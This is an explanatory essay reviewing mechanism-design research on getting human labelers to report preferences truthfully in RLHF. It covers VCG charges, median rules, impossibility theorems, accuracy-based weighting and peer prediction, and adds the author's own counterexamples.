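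The best evidence comes from recommender systems. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told half to expect personalized recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from the others on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behavior to the algorithm in real life, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones.

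So ordinary people do think about how a system will use their feedback. But pressing "like" more often when likes count could be a clearer way of reporting an honest taste, though ignoring a song one likes is closer to a lie. More importantly, each listener was shaping her own recommendations, over which she has much control, while a labeler shares one model with everybody else. People do also try to influence what others see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalized identities in other people's feeds.

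Evidence about paid annotators suggests a more mundane problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes no bad intent and expects unmonitored annotators to answer at random to save effort. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors had lost their jobs for having a chatbot do their work. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. Deliberately picking the worst answer is sabotage, though this is a single anecdote, and none of these people was trying to move a model closer to their own taste.

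The mechanism does little to make annotators like these think carefully. Someone who doesn't care about the model minimizes her charge by guessing what the others will report, and someone who cares a little has hardly any reason to think hard. If 99 colleagues report (0.2, 0.8), a labeler who would hold (0.6, 0.4) after careful reading gains only 0.005, or half a percent of a one-unit wage, by reporting that instead of copying them. The charge makes lying more expensive than honesty, but it doesn't compensate labelers for the effort of forming an opinion.

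Some annotators may have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real view, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when an experimenter swapped their preferences. If a labeler has no stable $p_i$, there is nothing to compare her report with under the truthfulness condition. Every method of learning from preferences faces this problem, but reporting exact probabilities is harder for her than choosing the answer she prefers.

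A labeler also has to recognize that honesty is in her interest. In *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, Kawagoe and Mori (2001) tested the pivotal mechanism, a form of VCG for deciding on a public project, in the laboratory. They point out that in any given situation, some lie does just as well as the truth, which makes it hard for participants to see that truth-telling is the dominant strategy. Such ties don't arise under the arithmetic mean with KL, though in a large group a labeler may lose too little by lying to notice. A developer would probably do better to tell labelers plainly that honesty is their best policy than to hope they work it out from the formula.

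### The minimum rule and pooled rewards

Even for ideal labelers, the theory covers less than it first appears to. Park and colleagues use the minimum rule to show how one person can manipulate the pool, yet Theorem 5.2 doesn't supply a charge for that rule. For negative α, the distance can be written as

$$d_\alpha(P_i, p) = \frac{1}{1+|\alpha|}\left(\sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{p(a)}{P_i(a)}\right)^{|\alpha|} - 1\right).$$

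The pool's weights and the labeler's each sum to one, so if the two lists differ, the pool must give some answer more weight than she does. For that answer, the ratio of the pool's weight to hers is above 1, and the power of that ratio grows without limit as α goes to minus infinity. In the limit, every pool except her own opinion is infinitely bad for her, and VCG can't compare sums of infinities.

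For each labeler i, take the largest ratio p(a)/P_i(a) over all the answers. The normalized minimum is the pool p that makes the highest of these ratios, across all labelers, as low as possible. In the paper's example, the ratio is 5/3 for every labeler, including the dissenter. The minimum rule therefore optimizes for the worst-off labeler, while VCG relies on a sum over all labelers. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a charge that would make the minimum rule truthful, though it doesn't rule one out.

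Theorem 4.3 has a different problem. It connects the two ways of combining feedback, merging rewards and pooling opinions. Each labeler's opinion gives answer a a probability proportional to $e^{r_i(a)}$, where $r_i$ is her reward, and the merged reward is

$$R_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i(a)}\right),$$

or the plain average at α = 0. According to the theorem, turning the merged rewards into probabilities gives the same result as pooling the opinions, provided that the labelers' rewards share a common bound.

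A counterexample of my own shows that that condition is too weak. Suppose one labeler has rewards (0, 0) for two answers and another has (0, 2), so both have the same lowest reward and no reward exceeds 2. Their opinions are (0.5, 0.5) and about (0.12, 0.88). At α = 1, pooling these opinions gives the first answer a probability of 0.31, while merging the rewards before computing an opinion gives it 0.19.

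The gap comes from the rescaling that turns rewards into opinions, which divides each $e^{r_i(a)}$ by the labeler's total over all the answers. That total is 2 for the first labeler and about 8.4 for the second. Merging the rewards keeps the totals, so the second labeler counts about four times as much, whereas pooling the opinions discards the totals. The theorem holds if every labeler has the same total. Adding a suitable constant to each labeler's rewards makes the totals equal without changing anyone's opinion. The theorem also holds without this adjustment at α = 0, where the totals cancel.

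The proof of truthfulness doesn't use Theorem 4.3, so the charge's ability to induce truthful reporting doesn't depend on that theorem. But the developer can't assume that pooling truthful opinions also carries out the welfare rule he intended for rewards.

### What the experiments tested

Park and colleagues' experiments mainly concern the personalization half of the paper. They trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and measured how accurately the models predicted the choices of five individual workers. To illustrate aggregation, they combined reward functions and printed sample outputs showing how the text changes with the rule used. No labeler in these experiments reported a probabilistic opinion, had to pay anything or could gain from lying, so the evidence for the mechanism is entirely mathematical.

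## Truthful feedback and the alignment of the trained model

A developer can measure how well a model fits the labelers' feedback, but a good fit is no evidence that the feedback was honest. Among the three labelers who hold (0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), the dissenter might report (1, 0). A model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.47 would then match the average report. It would also do well on new questions if the same people answered them in the same way. But the developer's averaging rule would give 0.33 if it were applied to the labelers' true views.

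Alignment therefore requires both honest reports and a good rule for combining them. A method can meet one requirement without the other. If a developer ignores all feedback and always favors the first answer, his method is truthful because no one can gain by lying, but his model is useless. The arithmetic mean works well if everyone is honest, but it rewards exaggeration. Even a developer who meets both requirements serves his labelers, who may differ from his users. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that anonymous pooling already determines how much each person counts, because that depends on who enters the labeling pool.

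### What a single lie can cost

Thomas Kleine Buening and three co-authors published *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In their model, every answer has a list of numerical features, which might stand for warmth or brevity, and every labeler has a weight for each feature. Her reward for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. She only chooses between pairs of answers, and the developer estimates her weights from those choices. She lies by choosing as if she had different weights.

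Their simplest example has two labelers and two answers. Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0) and labeler 2 has weights (0, 1).

| Answer | Features | Labeler 1's reward | Labeler 2's reward | True total | Total if labeler 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A developer who maximizes the labelers' total payoff picks a if both labelers are honest. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike a feature that she is actually indifferent to, he picks b. Her payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. The developer's model is still optimal for the preferences he received.

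The damage can be far larger in their worst case. Suppose that 100 labelers each give weight 0.01 to a feature that answer a has in full, so answer a is worth about 1 to them in total. Another labeler gets a tiny benefit from answer b and none from answer a. The only other feature b offers is one that nobody values. If she claims to give that feature the maximum weight of 1, her reported value for b narrowly exceeds the other 100 labelers' combined value for a. The developer then picks b, and total welfare drops from about 1 to almost nothing.

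This attack works because the honest labelers' preferences are only a hundredth as strong as the method allows. A developer could block it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but would then treat a mild preference like a strong one, even when the difference is real.

### Why truthfulness without charges can be so costly

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three alternatives can win, the only deterministic voting rule under which no voter can gain by lying is a dictatorship. A dictatorship always picks one particular voter's favorite.

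Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to RLHF by giving each answer its own feature, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking. A truthful training method then acts as a truthful voting rule, so it must either follow one labeler's ranking or select from only two answers.

Obeying one labeler can greatly reduce the total value to all labelers. Suppose this dictator values answer x at 1 and answer y at 0.99, while the other N − 1 labelers value y at 1 and x at almost nothing. She chooses x, for a total value of about 1, when y would have given almost N. Limiting the choice to two answers can be even worse, because everyone may consider both worthless.

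Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose each labeler has a different favorite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them value the same runner-up at 0.99. The lottery never selects the runner-up because it always selects some labeler's favorite. Using an extension of the theorem to random rules, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with N labelers, any truthful method achieves at most 1/N of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 1% with 100 labelers. The loss can vanish in easier cases, such as when everyone has the same favorite.

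### How charges avoid the problem

This result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, because the voting theorem assumes that people care only about which alternative wins, and people who face a charge also care about how much they pay.

With VCG charges, the developer in the runner-up example picks the runner-up. Nobody pays, because he would have made the same choice without any one of the 100 labelers. A labeler could get her own favorite chosen by claiming an enormous value for it, but she would pay about 98 to gain 0.01.

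Charges also remove the incentive to lie in the two-labeler example. If labeler 1 is honest, she gets 1/2 and pays nothing. If she lies, she gets 3/4 but pays 1/2, the amount labeler 2 loses, and ends up with 1/4.

### How restricting preferences avoids it

The theorem also assumes that voters may have any ranking. With two answers, the pooled opinion is a single number, and Park and colleagues assume that each labeler wants it close to her own opinion. Under that restriction, the developer can get truthful feedback without charging labelers by using the median instead of the mean.

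Suppose the median is below a labeler's opinion. Any report above the median leaves it unchanged, and a report below it can only move it further from her opinion. The same argument applies in reverse if the median is above her opinion. This is true however much she cares about the result, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how much money a unit of distance is worth to her. The median also resists groups that lie together, a classic result that Hao and Duan (2026) recall in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*.

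A drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far a minority's views are from the majority's. Reports of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have a median of 0.2 and a mean of 1/3. If distance is the KL divergence used earlier, the labelers' total dissatisfaction is 0.382 under the median and 0.236 under the mean. Under the median, all of the dissatisfaction is the dissenter's, and the median would still be 0.2 if she reported 0.99.

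Taking the median can also fail when there are three or more possible answers. If three labelers are each certain of a different answer, the median weight on every answer is zero, so the weights cannot be rescaled to sum to one.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to feature weights instead of answers. They first compute a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each labeler's weights, the weights that make her observed choices most probable. They surround each estimate with a region that very likely contains the weights she reported. For every combination of weights within those regions, they take the median weight for each feature. They then score each possible model pessimistically, using the combination that makes it look worst, and choose the model with the highest score.

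Their central assumption is that the developer can set the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. If he knew the reported weights exactly, he would turn a feature all the way up if its median weight were positive and all the way down if it were negative. A labeler who wants more of a feature can't gain by exaggerating, because raising her reported weight from 1 to 100 never changes the sign of the median.

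The assumption excludes the voting examples above, where raising the probability of one answer lowers that of another. It is also hard to satisfy in practice. A model that gives more thorough answers will usually give longer ones, so a developer can't set thoroughness and length separately.

With finite data, truthfulness is only approximate. For d features and n comparisons per labeler, labeler i's gain from lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

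$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is larger when her comparisons say little about some of the models the developer might end up choosing. To halve this bound, he needs roughly four times as many comparisons from her. The guarantee also assumes that he decides which pairs she compares. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors who understand the rule can influence the result through the comparisons they provide, as well as through their labels.

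If everyone is honest, the average welfare loss is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(N/\delta)}{N}} + C\,N\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the best model. The factor N in the second term is expensive. Leaving logarithms aside, a developer who goes from 10 labelers to 100 needs 100 times as many comparisons from each to keep that term from growing, or 1,000 times as many in all.

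The first term has a more serious flaw, because its proof assumes that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their mean, which fails when preferences are skewed. Suppose two-thirds of labelers give a feature weight −1, one-third give it +3, and the feature's level can range from −1 to 1. The mean weight is +1/3, so the best level is 1, which gives an average welfare of 1/3. The median weight is −1, so the method picks a level of −1, which gives an average welfare of −1/3. The gap stays at 2/3 however many labelers take part. The claim that the method converges to the best model therefore needs an extra assumption, such as symmetric preferences.

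This also weakens their objection that payments are often impractical. Collecting the extra comparisons may cost more than adjusting contractors' wages, and the median may still override a minority with strong preferences. The objection still holds for unpaid users. The median also has the advantage of using ordinary comparisons, whereas Park and colleagues need labelers to state probabilities. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) partly closes that gap by studying VCG for resource allocation when participants only compare options.

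### What people report, what they want and what keeps them honest

Other researchers study different kinds of reporters, with different goals. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as departments of a company. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) considers advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. Hao and Duan consider labelers who give feedback over repeated rounds.

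| Work | What participants report | What they want | What keeps them honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Probabilities over answers | A pooled opinion close to their own | A VCG charge |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Choices between pairs of answers | A model with high reward for them | The median of estimated weights |
| Sun and colleagues | A reward model and a group size | A model with high reward for the group | A VCG-style charge |
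| Soumalias and colleagues | Rewards for candidate replies | Replies that favor them | A payment that works with approximate optimization |
| Hao and Duan | Probabilities that one answer is better | More weight in later rounds | Loss of weight for inaccurate reports |

Sun and colleagues address a weakness in Park and colleagues' setup by modeling groups that care about the trained model rather than an intermediate pool. The developer maximizes the groups' total reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the developer doesn't charge the groups, one that sees some merit in every answer, but likes some more than others, can always gain by understating its value for the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

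Their charge is the VCG charge with the drift penalty included. They also prove that, for common penalties such as KL divergence, any other truthful payment differs from it only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. A developer can therefore add a flat fee or a flat wage, but can't make the charge vary less with a group's report and still keep it truthful. The method works only when the objective is a sum over groups, so it doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the least satisfied group.

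The charges require one extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest either stopping those runs early, which preserves truthfulness but can make some charges negative, or reusing saved versions of the model from the main run, which no longer strictly guarantees truthfulness. They also show that if errors distort each reported reward by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

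Park and co-authors tested the idea on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, using two simulated groups rather than people who could choose whether to lie. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humor. In the other task, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of Reddit summaries. To save computation, they chose among blends of models, each trained on a single reward. Without charges, a group did better if it overstated its size or reported a reward model tilted against the other group's preferences. With charges, honesty gave the highest utility in every case. The theorem already implied the result with charges, so the more informative finding is that, without them, such simple lies benefit a group in a real language model.

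Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because it requires the exact best outcome, which a platform can't find among all possible replies, and using an approximate one can make lying profitable. Their platform instead generates a limited set of candidate replies and draws one at random. A reply is more likely to be drawn if the advertisers report high rewards for it and if the ordinary model would have been likely to write it. A different payment formula, from the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, gives advertisers an incentive to report truthfully however few candidates the platform generates. Park and colleagues don't face this problem because they have an exact formula for the pool.

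Advertising also shows that truthful reports can still leave a model poorly aligned with users. The advertisers reveal exactly what they want, but only the pull toward the ordinary model protects the user, and the platform decides how strong that pull should be.

### Accuracy as a substitute for payment

Hao and Duan start every labeler with the same weight. After each round, the developer learns which answer was really better and multiplies her weight by 1 − αL, where L is the average squared gap between her reports and the outcomes. If she believes that an answer is better with probability p and reports q, she expects a squared gap of

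$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when q = p.

Whether workers report honestly depends on the exact formula used to weight them. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a worker keeps full weight if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, half if it is within 0.5, and none otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6 honestly, and 0.6 if she reports 0.8. Multiplying weights by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the worker's loss, is a standard method in online learning, but it also rewards exaggeration. The median fails in Hao and Duan's 2024 setting because each labeler wants the developer to select her report, so all the reports converge on one point, which may differ from what the labelers think.

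They prove that the developer's total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. The bound on the average excess per round therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly. Always reporting 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25 per round, and with 100 labelers the bound falls below 0.25 only after about 330 rounds, or more than six years of weekly updates. Actual performance may be much better than this worst-case bound.

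A bigger limitation is that the method needs a correct answer. In the original paper, this comes from customers' experience. The 2026 version focuses on questions such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can answer later. Such checks are unavailable in generic crowdsourcing, according to that version. On matters of taste, the method treats disagreement as error. If customers prefer the first answer 20% of the time, a labeler who honestly reports 0.6 has an expected squared gap of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for one who reports 0.2. The first labeler loses influence over time, which may suit a developer who wants to predict what most customers like, but not one who wants to account for disagreement.

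When there is no correct answer, a developer can compare labelers with each other. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, reward each labeler according to how many pairs of items she ranks in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. They prove that honesty gives the best distribution of payments under a broad class of statistical models, including ones in which individual rankings scatter around a common order. The method could give bored annotators a reason to pay attention. It works less well when labelers deeply disagree, because a labeler who knows she is in the minority can expect to earn more by copying the majority.

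### When ordinary RLHF is already truthful

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that needs neither payments nor a known correct answer. For each question, the rule picks one labeler at random and answers according to her report. A labeler loses nothing by being honest, because her report matters only if she is picked, and an honest report then gets her the answer she prefers. A single model can match the rule's results on average by giving each answer as often as the random draw would.

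They also prove that ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule, and is truthful in that limit, if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble the ones the model later faces. This is consistent with the examples where lying helps a labeler, because the labelers in those examples want something different. Park and colleagues' labeler with the opinion (0.6, 0.4) wants the first answer to appear 60% of the time and exaggerates to get there. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, a labeler who prefers the first answer wants it every time. Her honest vote already counts in full, so she has nothing to exaggerate.

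Counting votes still doesn't measure how strongly people feel. In the worst case, a majority with a slight preference overrides a minority with a strong one, and the welfare loss has no limit. The loss was moderate in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But among the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers, some would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

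How much truthful feedback matters for a deployed model depends on how much its developer relies on labelers. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that training after the initial stage aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave. Labelers can gain less by misreporting when such a document determines more of the model's behavior, but that behavior then depends more on who writes the document.
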